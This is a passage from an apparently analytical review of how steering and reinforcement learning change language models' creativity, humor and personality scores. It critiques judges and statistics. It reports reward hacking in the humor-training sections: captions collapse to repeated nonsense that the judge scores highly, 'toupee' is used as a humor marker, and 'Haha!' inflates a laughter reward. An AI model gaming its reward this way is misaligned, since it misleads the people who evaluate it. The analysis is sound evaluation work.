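In creativity studies, the judge more often rates quality. *BILLY* (Pai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built vectors for personas such as a creative professional and an environmentalist, then steered with the average of those vectors. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to four sets of creativity questions from 1 to 5 for originality and elaboration. On alternative uses for objects, steering raised Qwen 2.5's average originality from 4.03 to 4.71. On a task that asks for examples of a category, such as square things, it raised Llama 3.1's from 2.57 to 4.53. Length is unlikely to explain gains this large, because Llama's steered answers averaged 476 tokens, compared with 407 for its unsteered ones.

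Style is a more plausible alternative. In one example, the model redesigned a hospital and proposed "Community Gardens" when steered by the environmentalist vector alone. With the creative vector added, it proposed "Fractal Forests", in which "ephemeral gardens grow within glass domes, bathing visitors in iridescent mosaics". The paper calls this a conceptual fusion, but a skeptical reader might see a garden under glass, described in grander language. OpenAI's models gave high scores to literary-sounding nonsense in Heilig's experiment, so such answers would be worth rewriting in plain words and scoring again.

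Pai and colleagues also collected 132 scores from 11 volunteers, using three samples per task for each of three methods. The volunteers rated the steered answers highest on both originality and elaboration in all four tasks, which is good evidence that the improvement isn't limited to the judge's scores. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the volunteers' average scores was 0.73 for originality but only 0.43 for elaboration.

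The judge's elaboration scores had little room to rise. For alternative uses, it gave all three unsteered models averages between 4.69 and 4.94 out of 5, and steering raised these by no more than 0.15. The volunteers' average score rose from 3.43 to 4.08.

The closest prompting equivalent to the blended vector was a prompt that asked one model to answer from several professional perspectives. The judge preferred steering to this prompt on originality in most comparisons, but human raters did not check those comparisons.

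### Strange stories and seven scores

In *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, Vechtomova, French and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B write stories with the dreamlike, unsettling quality of films by Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch. They built a steering vector from pairs of passages, one neutral and the other strange and literary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the stories from 1 to 5 on each of seven qualities, including imagery, register (how literary the language is), coherence and estrangement (how far the story makes ordinary things seem strange).

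At steering strengths from 2 to 6, register scores rose from about 1.8 to 3.3, but estrangement scores stayed between 1.2 and 1.6. The model described a coat that hung "like a ghost of another era", which is literary but not strange. With a single score for literary quality, this might have looked like success. Between strengths of 7.5 and 8, estrangement rose from 2.5 to 3.5, while coherence fell from 3.8 to about 2.7.

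The original pairs differed in both register and strangeness, so the researchers wrote new pairs in which both passages were literary but only one contained an impossible event. The judge's scores confirmed that the passages were similar in register (2.45 and 2.68) and imagery (3.17 and 3.21) but very different in estrangement (4.12 and 1.88). Olson and colleagues did not match their creativity prompts for events in this way. Stories steered with both the new and old vectors scored about 2.0 to 3.3 on estrangement and were generally more coherent than those at a strength of 8.

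The judge's scores were less useful for comparing steering with prompting. Stories from prompts that asked for fragmented prose scored 3.78 for strange syntax, and stories steered with both vectors scored 2.44. The prompted stories used ellipses, sentence fragments and lowercase letters, while the steered ones used complete sentences that contradicted each other, such as "The bus was late. The bus was early." The judge counted both as strange syntax, but another model that read the judge's written reasons, without knowing which method had produced the stories, described two different phenomena.

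Six people read 16 of the stories blind. They rated the steered stories 3.75 for strangeness and the prompted ones 3.46, a small difference for so few readers. In direct comparisons, they chose the steered story as stranger 16 times out of 24, and random choice would produce a result at least that high about 8% of the time. The difference between the methods was much clearer in their comments. They mentioned impossible or disturbing content in the steered stories, but mostly formatting and rambling in the prompted ones. A short free-text question like this is easy to add to any rating study.

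### What the standard controls rule out

A **dose-response curve** shows how a score changes with steering strength. A steady rise over several strengths is good evidence that the vector, rather than a lucky batch of replies, raised the score. It doesn't show what the vector changed in the text, because markers also increase with strength. In the estranged stories, register rose with strength well before estrangement did.

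Coherence scores rule out gains that come with broken text, provided the judge can recognize it. General multiple-choice exams are a poor substitute because they require almost no writing. Izawa and colleagues steered two models toward six traits, including humor. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, mostly changed by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths that made the models' writing incoherent.

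Steering with a **random vector** of the same length tests whether any disturbance of that size would raise the score. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used two versions, one with a random direction and one built from the real examples with their labels shuffled. Both had effects near zero, while the real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large. But shuffling the labels removes every systematic difference between the two sets of replies. In the earlier humor example, where $v = 0.3\,u_T + 0.8\,u_M$, it would bring the coefficients for both jokes and exclamation marks to about zero. The control therefore shows that the difference between the sets matters, but not which part of it.

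A **prompting baseline** shows that steering isn't needed if a prompt does as well with the same side effects. The prompt has to be a good one. In SteerScope, the fixed template gained less than the prompts written for each concept and lost almost three times as much relevance, so comparing steering with only the template would have made steering look better. Even a strong prompt doesn't correct the judge's errors, because the same judge scores both sets of replies.

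A humor vector that added only a playful tone could pass all four checks. Its score would rise with steering strength, its replies would stay coherent, and a random vector would not have a similar effect. It might even score higher than a prompt that produced real jokes, if the judge gave more points for tone than for jokes.

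## Whether gains on one creativity or humor measure carry over to others

A humor vector that scores well with a judge by adding only a playful tone will probably do worse with wedding guests. Researchers can check for this by testing whether a gain on one measure carries over to another that they did not use to build or tune the steering. In a July 2026 study of creativity, two steering methods tied on a word test but differed when people rated longer answers.

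### Scaling weights instead of adding a vector

CreativityNeuro, a method from Schapiro and colleagues, multiplies some of a model's weights by a constant. To choose the weights, it runs the model on ten creative prompts and ten uncreative ones. One of the six prompt sets contrasts "Surprise me" with "Be precise", and another contrasts unusual uses for a brick with common ones.

Each weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies an activation $x_j$ at every token $t$. The method scores the weight's importance as

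$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \sum_t |x_j(t)|$$

A weight is therefore important if it is large and its input is strongly active. If a weight is 0.4 and its inputs add up to 100 on the creative prompts and 20 on the uncreative ones, it scores 40 and 8 respectively. The method selects the weights that rank in the top fraction $\rho$ for the creative prompts but not for the uncreative ones, and multiplies each by $1+\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a selected weight of 0.4 becomes 0.6. The model doesn't have to write anything, and nobody has to score examples.

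The rival method was a steering vector built from the model's own answers to the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten unrelated nouns. The researchers subtracted the average activations for the lowest-scoring quarter of answers from the average for the highest-scoring quarter. They tried many settings of both methods on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and kept the settings that did best on the same task.

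Averaged over the models, weight scaling reached the 94.1st human percentile, the vector the 93.9th, and the best prompting method the 87.9th. The test prompt already told every model to be "as original and unusual as possible", so weight scaling and the vector did more than a simple instruction to be creative.

### What 720 people thought of longer answers

The researchers then used weight scaling on two other tasks, with the settings that had worked best for naming words. One was the Alternative Uses Test, with a brick, a paperclip and a fork as the objects. In the other, the Task Task, the model has to come up with a game-show challenge. One steered model's challenge was to build a periscope from items that included two mirrors, a broomstick and a stack of encyclopedias.

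For each model, task and method, 30 people rated answers on sliders from 0 to 100. Each person saw five steered and five unsteered answers in random order, without labels. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to have the same mean and spread, which removes differences in how harshly people rate. Weight scaling had these average effects:

| Task | Quality | Effect (Cohen's $d$) |
|---|---|---:|
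| Alternative Uses | Originality | +0.36 |
| Alternative Uses | Surprise | +0.43 |
| Alternative Uses | Usefulness | Lower |
| Task Task | Originality | +0.40 |
| Task Task | Creativity | +0.24 |

Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is that of single ratings, a $d$ of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen steered answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsteered one about 60% of the time. The steering vector had no reliable effect on either task.

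The loss of usefulness matters if creative ideas have to be appropriate as well as new. One steered answer proposed turning a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out the pages, gluing in wood strips and tuning some metal or glass. Raters found this very original but not very useful, perhaps because the marimba makes little use of the book. Schapiro and colleagues argue that the loss was predictable, since originality and usefulness already correlated at −0.49 among unsteered answers. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also suggests that steering may mostly move answers along an existing trade-off. An index combining originality, surprise and usefulness rose by 15.2%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

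### Two measures that favor different methods

The researchers also measured how much each model repeats itself. For the word task, they counted how often each model used its ten most frequent words. For the other tasks, they used a separate language model to turn each answer into a vector, then averaged the cosine similarity between answers.

| Measure | Weight scaling | Steering vector |
|---|---:|---:|
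| Word task, human percentile | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| Word task, share of words from the model's ten favorites | −10.2 points | −6.6 points |
| Alternative Uses, similarity between answers | −2.4% | −6.6% |
| Alternative Uses, rated originality | +0.36 | No reliable gain |
| Task Task, similarity between answers | −5.5% | −3.0% |
| Task Task, rated originality | +0.40 | No reliable gain |

A team that measured only similarity on the Alternative Uses Test would have preferred the vector to weight scaling, but asking people about originality would have reversed that preference. Both measures can be right, since a doorstop, a bookend and a paperweight are fairly different uses for a brick, but none of them is original. Differences in wording can also lower the similarity score without changing the ideas.

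On the word task, the vector may have strengthened a way of choosing distant words that doesn't help with inventing a game show. It probably didn't make the models repeat a memorized list, because the share of favorite words fell from 25.5% to 18.9%.

Weight scaling also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by an average of 3.13 percentage points. Accuracy fell by another 0.71 points when the weights important for MMLU questions were left unscaled, although this should have reduced the loss.

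### How much the ratings can support

The paper states that each text received exactly 10 ratings, but 30 people giving 10 ratings each would average only 7.5 ratings for each of 40 texts. A bigger problem is that there were only 20 steered and 20 unsteered answers per model and task. The significance tests treat the raters as a sample from a larger population but don't do the same for the texts. If three of the 20 steered answers happened to be brilliant, more raters would confirm their quality but wouldn't show that the method usually produces such answers.

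A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let $r$ be the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between texts in the same condition. With 20 texts and 150 ratings per condition, the standard error of the difference between conditions, in standard deviations, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{r}{20}+\frac{1-r}{150}\right)}$$

Adding raters reduces only the second term. A test that ignores the texts sets $r$ to 0 and calls any $d$ above 0.23 significant.

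| Share of variance from texts | Smallest $d$ that should count as significant | False positives if the test ignores texts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.23 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 25% |

Schapiro and colleagues report that four of the six models had significant gains in originality on the Alternative Uses Test, but that count may be too high. The average gain over all six models is more reliable because it is based on 120 steered texts. If $r$ is 0.2, the standard error of that average is about 0.07, so the average gain of 0.36 is about five standard errors above zero.

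That average still covers only three objects, and the Task Task used a single prompt. One of the objects, a brick, also appears in one of the prompt sets that the method uses to select weights. For any model whose best setting came from that set, the Alternative Uses Test was not entirely new.

Schapiro and colleagues conclude that changing weights generalizes better than adding vectors, but the evidence for this comparison is weaker than the evidence for weight scaling alone. The two methods started from different material, because the vector came from high-scoring word lists and the weights came from prompts, many of which had nothing to do with naming words. A vector built from the same prompts would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers made one but left it out of the human study because it reached only the 87.8th percentile on the word task. That vector might have carried over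 better than the one they tested. They also acknowledge that they tried only one standard kind of steering vector, and that newer methods adjust the vector to the context.

### Training a model on a humor score

Reinforcement learning optimizes a measure more strongly than steering does. The model writes several answers to each prompt, an automated score called a reward ranks them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Over hundreds of steps, the model can learn to produce whatever scores well, including answers that the reward scores too highly.

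In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) applied this to *New Yorker* cartoon captions. The reward came mainly from a judge trained on people's ratings of captions. When people had rated two captions clearly differently, the judge picked the higher-rated one 64.65% of the time. Lange first fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on the top-rated tenth of human captions, then trained it further against the judge. Some versions of the reward also included a score for being surprising but relevant.

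The results depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. At a low rate, the judge's average score stayed near 0.85, and more than 70% of the captions were identical to the fine-tuned model's. At a rate 100 times higher, training on the judge alone raised the score to 1.09, but the model gave the same text for all 44 cartoons in the validation set. Models that collapsed this way produced captions such as "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle". The judge scored these repeated captions higher than the fine-tuned model's 44 different ones.

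Lange tried to fix the judge by adding nonsense captions with a humor score of zero to its training data. Some nonsense captions still scored higher than real ones, and the judge's accuracy on human-written captions fell from 81% to 62%.

In the human test, 46 people ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons, one by a person, one by the fine-tuned model, and one by a model trained with reinforcement learning at the cautious rate. People preferred the fine-tuned model's caption to the other model's 51.8% of the time (p = 0.28). This is weak evidence about carry-over because the judge's score had hardly risen. The test was also less precise than one with 920 independent rankings, since everyone saw the same 20 cartoons. If the true preference varies between cartoons with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% interval is about 42% to 61%.

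The judge and the people disagreed more clearly about human-written captions. The judge picked the models' captions over human ones about 60% of the time, whereas people picked the human captions over the two models' captions 75% and 79% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the people saw human captions from the top-rated tenth, while the judge saw a wider sample.

In a second task, the model replaced one word in a news headline to make it funny. The training data contained many jokes about Donald Trump's hair, and every version of the model learned to use "toupee" as a marker of humor. In a headline about German police averting a terrorist attack, these versions changed "attack" to "toupee", and the judge gave the result a high score.

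### When a combined score hides the humor score

Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, trained a larger Qwen3 model to be good-humored in conversations about office chores. The reward included the probability that another model, replying as the listener, would start with laughter. After the last of three training runs, the combined evaluation score had risen by 0.0903 to 0.74. The humor part had risen by 0.0092, less than the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance.

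The combined score for a conversation is

$$C = F(1-S)(1+0.5T)B$$

where $F$ is the share of replies that stay on topic, $S$ measures repetition and $T$ is the humor score. $B$ is 0 if any reply breaks certain formatting rules and 1 otherwise. The factors other than humor multiply to at most 1, so raising $T$ by 0.0092 adds roughly $0.5 \times 0.0092 = 0.005$ at most. Nearly all of the 0.0903 must have come from better behaved replies. A paper that reported only the combined score could easily have presented this as a gain in humor.

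Even the small rise in $T$ is hard to interpret, because Larson also found ways to raise the humor score without a joke. Adding "Haha!" to a reply multiplied the predicted probability of laughter by about 580 on average. Earlier laughter by the other speaker raised it too. Larson therefore removed laughter from both speakers' text before scoring, though this missed "xD" and a few emoji. An alternative reward, meant to detect surprising but understandable replies, accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies with their words shuffled, and Larson rejected it. All the measures in the study are automated, so they don't establish whether people would find the trained model funnier.

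### Training on a writing score

Studies of creative writing more often report human ratings. In *RLMR* (2025), training on a writing reward alone raised a model's quality score from 6.14 to 6.35 but lowered its score on a test of following complex instructions from 74.8% to 68.4%. In a human evaluation of 200 samples, raters were satisfied with this model's content less often than with that of a model whose reward also checked whether it followed instructions. Both models had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the human evaluation doesn't show whether the writing reward improved on the original model.

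*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports a much larger gain on an automated measure, from 3.31 to 3.93 on the developers' own writing test. In one of its human comparisons, evaluators preferred the trained model 28 times and its competitor 18 times, and rated them the same 120 times. Excluding ties, a split of 28 to 18 could easily arise by chance.

One reason for such modest results may be that many rewards don't track writing quality once the obvious errors are gone. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of texts in which people preferred one text even though both were grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length. Standard reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences, did little better than guessing. Models that wrote out an assessment first did better, but their accuracy varied greatly between genres. Training on rewards like these could still raise the score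 by fixing grammar or increasing length.

Researchers can also derive the reward from good writing instead of ratings. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) has a model learn criteria that separate expert texts from the trained model's own, then trains on those criteria. It reports large gains in academic writing, fiction and Wikipedia articles, but notes that the criteria may be biased toward its own model and don't fully capture expert quality.

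### Funnier jokes and more stereotyped ones

A gain in humor can also come with an unwanted change. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, had six open models each write five punchlines for each of 10,000 neutral joke setups. A program trained on Reddit upvotes scored how funny the jokes were, and a language model labeled stereotypes and toxicity. The researchers kept the highest-scoring punchline for each setup.

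| Level in the joke | Average humor score, by stereotyping | Average humor score, by toxicity |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.834 | 0.844 |
| Subtle or mild | 0.869 | 0.863 |
| Strong or severe | 0.891 | 0.900 |

When a language model also rated humor, humor correlated 0.10 with stereotyping and 0.21 with toxicity. These correlations are weak, but an optimizer that picks the funniest of many jokes can still favor stereotyped or toxic ones.

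Because the models wrote several punchlines for each setup, Dogra and colleagues suggest that adding a stereotype causes the higher humor score. But they report averages that compare the winning punchlines of different setups, and some setups may invite both better jokes and more stereotypes. Comparing a stereotyped punchline with an unstereotyped one for the same setup would be much stronger evidence.

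The study also used people's verdicts on satirical headlines by three older models. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Model | Stereotyped, among headlines people found funny | Stereotyped, among the rest |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 9 of 44 | 6 of 38 |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 39 | 5 of 55 |
| Mistral | 8 of 34 | 10 of 65 |
| All three | 25 of 117 (21%) | 21 of 158 (13%) |

All three differences point the same way, but together they could still be due to chance (p is about 0.08). The toxicity results are mixed and hard to trust, since the automated rater labeled about 82% of the original, serious news headlines as toxic, perhaps because the news was unpleasant.

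If the link between humor and stereotyping is real, a humor vector tuned on upvotes could raise its score partly by adding stereotypes. Whether the stereotypes make the text funnier or only raise its score depends on the audience. Some Reddit users may find them funny, in which case the vector would make the text funnier to those users but worse for most other purposes. Measuring stereotyping alongside humor would at least show whether stereotyping had increased.

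### What failed carry-over can mean

Suppose that a humor vector raises a judge's score for kettle advice but the same model's wedding toasts get no more laughs than before.

Steering may have increased only a marker of humor. The team can check this by removing the suspected marker from the steered replies and scoring them again. If the judge's score falls back to its level before steering, while people find the edited replies as funny as the unedited ones, the marker accounts for the gain. In the extreme case of Lange's collapsed models, this check was unnecessary because anyone who read the captions could see that the judge was wrong.

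The model may instead have become funnier only at kettle advice. If so, people should find its answers to new household questions funnier, even with the markers removed, but its toasts no funnier. Baer found that creativity training improved separate skills, which makes such a narrow gain plausible for people. The result would still be useful if the team claimed only that the model gives funnier household advice. The vector built from word lists may be another case of a narrow gain, but this is hard to tell because choosing distant words counts as a skill under one definition of creativity and a marker under another.

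A second test with low statistical power can also miss a real gain. The human study of CreativityNeuro, for example, would often have missed a small one. If $r$ is 0.2 and the vector truly raised originality by 0.2 standard deviations, a test that accounted for the texts would detect the gain in only about one model in five. The finding of "no reliable gain" is therefore compatible with some carry-over, though probably less than weight scaling achieved.

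To find out whether the second test is too weak, researchers can include a difference they already know exists. Lange's human study deliberately included one. The same people who saw almost no difference between the two models clearly preferred captions from the top-rated tenth of human entries, so they could recognize a large difference in humor, though they might have missed a small one. The toxicity rater in the study of satire would fail a similar check, because it labeled most serious headlines as toxic.

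Gains that carry over can also mislead if the same marker raises scores on both measures. In CreativityNeuro, that marker could be length, since raters may find longer answers more inventive. The marimba answer has 33 words, while the best unsteered answer about a book, which turns it into a planter, has 18. Two examples can't establish a pattern, and the answers came from different models. Asking raters to compare one-sentence summaries of the ideas would show how much of the gain remains without the extra detail.

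## Whether self-descriptions, chosen answers and actions change together

To measure a trait such as generosity, researchers can ask a model to rate its own generosity, have it choose between a generous answer and a selfish one, score what it writes about giving, or count the dollars it gives away in a game. If steering made the model more generous, we would expect all four measures to rise. If only one rises, steering may have changed only how the model fills in questionnaires, or even just which letter it picks in multiple-choice questions.

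### Meanings and letters

Multiple choice is the easiest of these measures to use, because a researcher can read off the probability the model gives each letter without needing a judge. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector built from multiple-choice questions steers a model toward an answer's meaning or only toward its letter.

They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviors as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, has the label "expected" for a chef and "taboo" for an engineer. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters read each scenario with the options A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected. Using the activations just before the answer, the researchers built vectors in the usual way from "taboo" to "expected", from "taboo" to "normal" and from "normal" to "expected". The effect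 of a vector is the change in

$$m = \log P(\text{target answer}) - \log P(\text{starting answer})$$

The average effect was 4.63 after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. The ratio of the target answer's probability to the starting answer's therefore rose by a factor of about $e^{4.63} \approx 100$.

This result can't separate "expected" from "C", because they were the same answer. The researchers kept the vectors and changed only the letters, so that A meant "expected", B meant "taboo" and C meant "normal". If the vector from "taboo" to "expected" carries the meaning, A should gain on B. If it carries the letters, C should gain on A, which would move the model from "expected" to "normal". With this assignment, the average shift toward the old letters was 3.00, a factor of about 20. The average shift toward the intended meaning was −0.33, a slight shift away from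 it.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift toward the old letters | Shift toward the intended meaning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Even the 2.18 could occur if steering depended little on what the answers mean. In that assignment, A still means taboo, so for two of the three vectors, making A less likely counts as a shift toward both the old letters and the intended meaning.

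In a larger test, Gao and colleagues also shuffled the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. Steering favored the third symbol in each set (C, Z or 3) more than it favored a particular row. The effect was much weaker with the new symbols. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers.

In some cases, models shifted more toward the intended meaning than toward the old symbols. In the larger test, Qwen shifted 2.20 toward the meaning and 1.55 toward the symbols. It also shifted more toward the meaning on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, while the other three models shifted more toward the letters. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, the average shift across all four models was larger toward the meaning in all five reassignments.

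The Social Chemistry result may depend on the layer as much as the task. The researchers steered three of the models near the middle of the network for Social Chemistry, but about three-quarters of the way through for NormBank. When they moved the NormBank vectors to the halfway point, the advantage for meaning also appeared on NormBank, though it was slight.

Building a vector under each of the six assignments of the letters and averaging the results partly fixes this. With the averaged vector, Llama and Gemma followed meanings instead of letters, and Mistral kept only a small preference for letters. The gain with the original letters also fell from 4.62 to 1.26. The averaged vector was just as long as the original, so most of the original gain evidently depended on the letters.

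Having the model answer in words doesn't fully solve the problem. The original vector raised the target word by 2.85, but a vector built from the label words alone, with no scenarios, raised it by 2.62. A vector can therefore make the word "expected" more likely without changing how the model judges cooking on a boat. Similarly, a humor vector built from questions in which B is always the funnier caption might mostly make the model more likely to answer "B".

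### When multiple choice and open writing disagree

Gao and colleagues also tested published vectors for three behaviors in two Llama 2 models. They compared the vectors' effects on multiple-choice answers and on replies to open questions, which three judges scored from 0 to 10. The table uses the median judge.

| Behavior | Model size | Change in multiple choice | Change in open writing |
|---|---|---:|---:|
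| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |

A team that used only multiple choice would have kept the refusal vector and discarded the sycophancy vector, while a team that used only open writing would have done the opposite. In open writing, averaged over the two models, refusal changed by −0.13 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.18) and sycophancy rose by 1.11 (0.57 to 1.75).

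The sizes of the changes in the two columns aren't comparable, because the scales differ and the researchers used a steering strength of 1 for multiple choice and 2 for writing. In one judge's scores (GPT-5.1), the average change in refusal was 0.00, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00, so steering must have left the refusal score the same for practically every reply. The refusal vector may have had little effect because the open questions gave the models no reason to refuse.

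Errors by the judges are a less likely explanation. Two people scored 180 of the replies without knowing which model or steering strength had produced them, and a third person settled large disagreements. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the final human scores. The researchers also compared steered with unsteered replies in 12 conditions, which is a more informative check for a steering study than the correlation. People and judges agreed in 10 of the 12 conditions on whether the behavior had increased.

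Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, also found that steering affected chosen answers more than writing. Their vectors were for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability). They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then used regression to find the direction in its activations that best predicted each trait score.

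In a test of the extraversion vector, the model picked the five statements that fitted it best from a list of ten. Steering reliably changed how many extraverted statements (such as "I make friends easily") it picked, but had limited influence on its open-ended writing. Half of the statements came from the questionnaire the vectors were based on, so the choice test was close to that material.

Some of the difference may come from how each study applied its vector. Frising and Balcells added it only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues kept adding theirs throughout each open reply. Adding the vector once can decide between two statements that are almost equally likely, but it may have little effect by the third sentence of a story.

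### Assigned personas and two behavioral tasks

A model that picks "I make friends easily" is still describing itself. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared self-descriptions with behavior in 12 models. They steered each model by prompting it with either an agreeable persona or a self-regulated one (able to control its impulses and pursue goals). The models rated themselves on standard questionnaires, then did one task for each persona.

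The task for the agreeable persona measured sycophancy. A model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The researchers counted how often the model switched its answer. Studies of people suggest that agreeable people conform more.

For the self-regulated persona, the researchers used the Columbia Card Task. The model has 32 face-down cards and says how many it would turn over. Good cards earn points, while a bad card loses points and ends the game. More self-regulated people tend to take fewer risks.

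Han and colleagues then used logistic regression to test how well the scores predicted whether the prompt had included a persona. If the persona changes a score, that score should help predict whether the persona was present. The ranges cover three ways of writing the persona prompts.

| Persona | Coefficient for the matching self-report | Coefficient for behavior |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
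| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

None of the risk-taking coefficients was statistically significant. The sycophancy coefficients were inconsistent, but the largest was significant. Self-reports poorly predicted behavior in models without these personas, a gap that Contreras reported too.

Logistic coefficients are hard to picture, but we can convert them roughly into differences between averages. Suppose that the scores are normally distributed, with the same spread with and without the persona, and that half of the prompts include it. If the persona shifts a score by $d$ standard deviations, the coefficient is

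$$\beta = d\sqrt{1+\frac{d^2}{4}}$$

The agreeable persona raised self-reported agreeableness by about 2.3 to 2.7 standard deviations, and sycophancy by at most 0.3. The self-report figure is especially rough because the regressions included six traits at once. A shift of 0.3 would still be almost as large as the gain in rated originality from CreativityNeuro, so personas did sometimes change behavior. But the effect was far smaller than the change in self-description, and it depended on how the researchers wrote the prompt.

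The self-reports weren't very specific either. The self-regulated persona raised conscientiousness even more than self-regulation, with coefficients of 4.2 to 4.8, and lowered openness.

### Whether the tasks measure the traits

A failure to change behavior is informative only if the behavior depends on the trait. The card task may not. Its prompt tells the model to maximize its points, and there is often a best answer. Suppose that 31 cards earn 10 points each and one loses 250. After $k$ good cards, the average gain from turning over one more is

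$$\frac{10(31-k)-250}{32-k} = \frac{60-10k}{32-k}$$

The expected gain from turning over another card is positive for the first six cards and zero for the seventh. A cautious persona and a reckless one could both calculate this and answer "six", in which case the task would measure arithmetic and obedience to the prompt.

The sycophancy task has a different weakness, which is that its moral dilemmas have no agreed answer. Switching after someone disagrees could therefore reflect sycophancy, open-mindedness or uncertainty. An agreeable person might also hold firm on a moral question while being kind to the person who disagrees.

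These objections weaken the conclusion that personas change only what models say about themselves, but they aren't evidence that personas change anything else. If the card task can't detect self-regulation, we still don't know whether the persona changed the model's self-regulation.

### How well self-reports predict behavior in people

People's self-reports don't predict single acts very well either. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behavior rarely exceeds 0.20 in people, so it would be unfair to expect a much higher correlation in a model.

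However, even a correlation of 0.20 implies a noticeable effect when self-reports change a lot. If the same relationship held in models and were causal, a rise of 2.5 standard deviations in agreeableness would raise sycophancy by $0.20 \times 2.5 = 0.5$ standard deviations. The estimates from the persona experiment ranged from about −0.05 to 0.3. The human comparison therefore explains much of the gap between the coefficients, but probably not all of it.

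Measuring more behaviors would make the comparison fairer. If each act correlates at 0.20 with a trait and the acts have nothing else in common, any two acts correlate at 0.04. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 25 different acts then has a reliability of 0.51, so it correlates with the trait at $\sqrt{0.51} = 0.71$. Repeating the card task 25 times wouldn't help as much, because the repetitions would share whatever is peculiar to that task.

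Kocielnik and colleagues tried a more specific questionnaire instead. It asks whether the model intends to behave in a particular way, such as to "flip cards carefully" in this game. In people, intentions like these correlate with behavior at about 0.47. They gave 11 models the questionnaire and the task, either in one conversation or in separate ones. The table gives correlations for the main self-report measure in each task.

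| Task | One conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Consistent confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In one conversation, the Big Five traits correlated at no more than 0.07 with the first three behaviors, so broad questionnaires were part of the problem. But answers to the more specific questionnaire predicted sycophancy only when they were still in the model's prompt. The model may have been staying consistent with those answers or following ideas from the questionnaire.

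The implicit bias result shows why relying on self-reports alone is risky. Models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations, whether or not both were measured in the same conversation. Steering toward that stated intention could increase the stereotyping.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behavior across separate conversations. Giving models personas made their self-reports more stable but didn't restore the correlation. For sycophancy, the correlation reached only 0.09.

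### Generous words and generous offers

In a game about dividing money, the action is closer to the trait being steered. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) used persona vectors to steer the small model Qwen 2.5 7B toward altruism. In the Dictator Game, the model receives \$100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave an average of \$15 without steering and \$55 at a steering strength of 3.

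The model's stated reasons changed too. The word "kind" appeared 0.02 times per reply without steering and 1.1 times at a strength of 3. At a strength of −3, "kind" disappeared and "utility" appeared 1.5 times, up from 0.2. But in the Dictator Game and a similar bargaining game, the model's offers rose again when the strength was pushed below −2, even as it wrote about maximizing its payoff.

Words and choices also changed by different proportions in the Apology Game, where the model has cost another player \$100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. When the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, the judge's altruism ratings tripled and the amount offered rose by 50%. These increases are hard to compare because an offer that starts above a third of the \$100 maximum can't triple. Replies also became less coherent at a strength of 5, and the stated reasoning sometimes didn't match the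 final choice.

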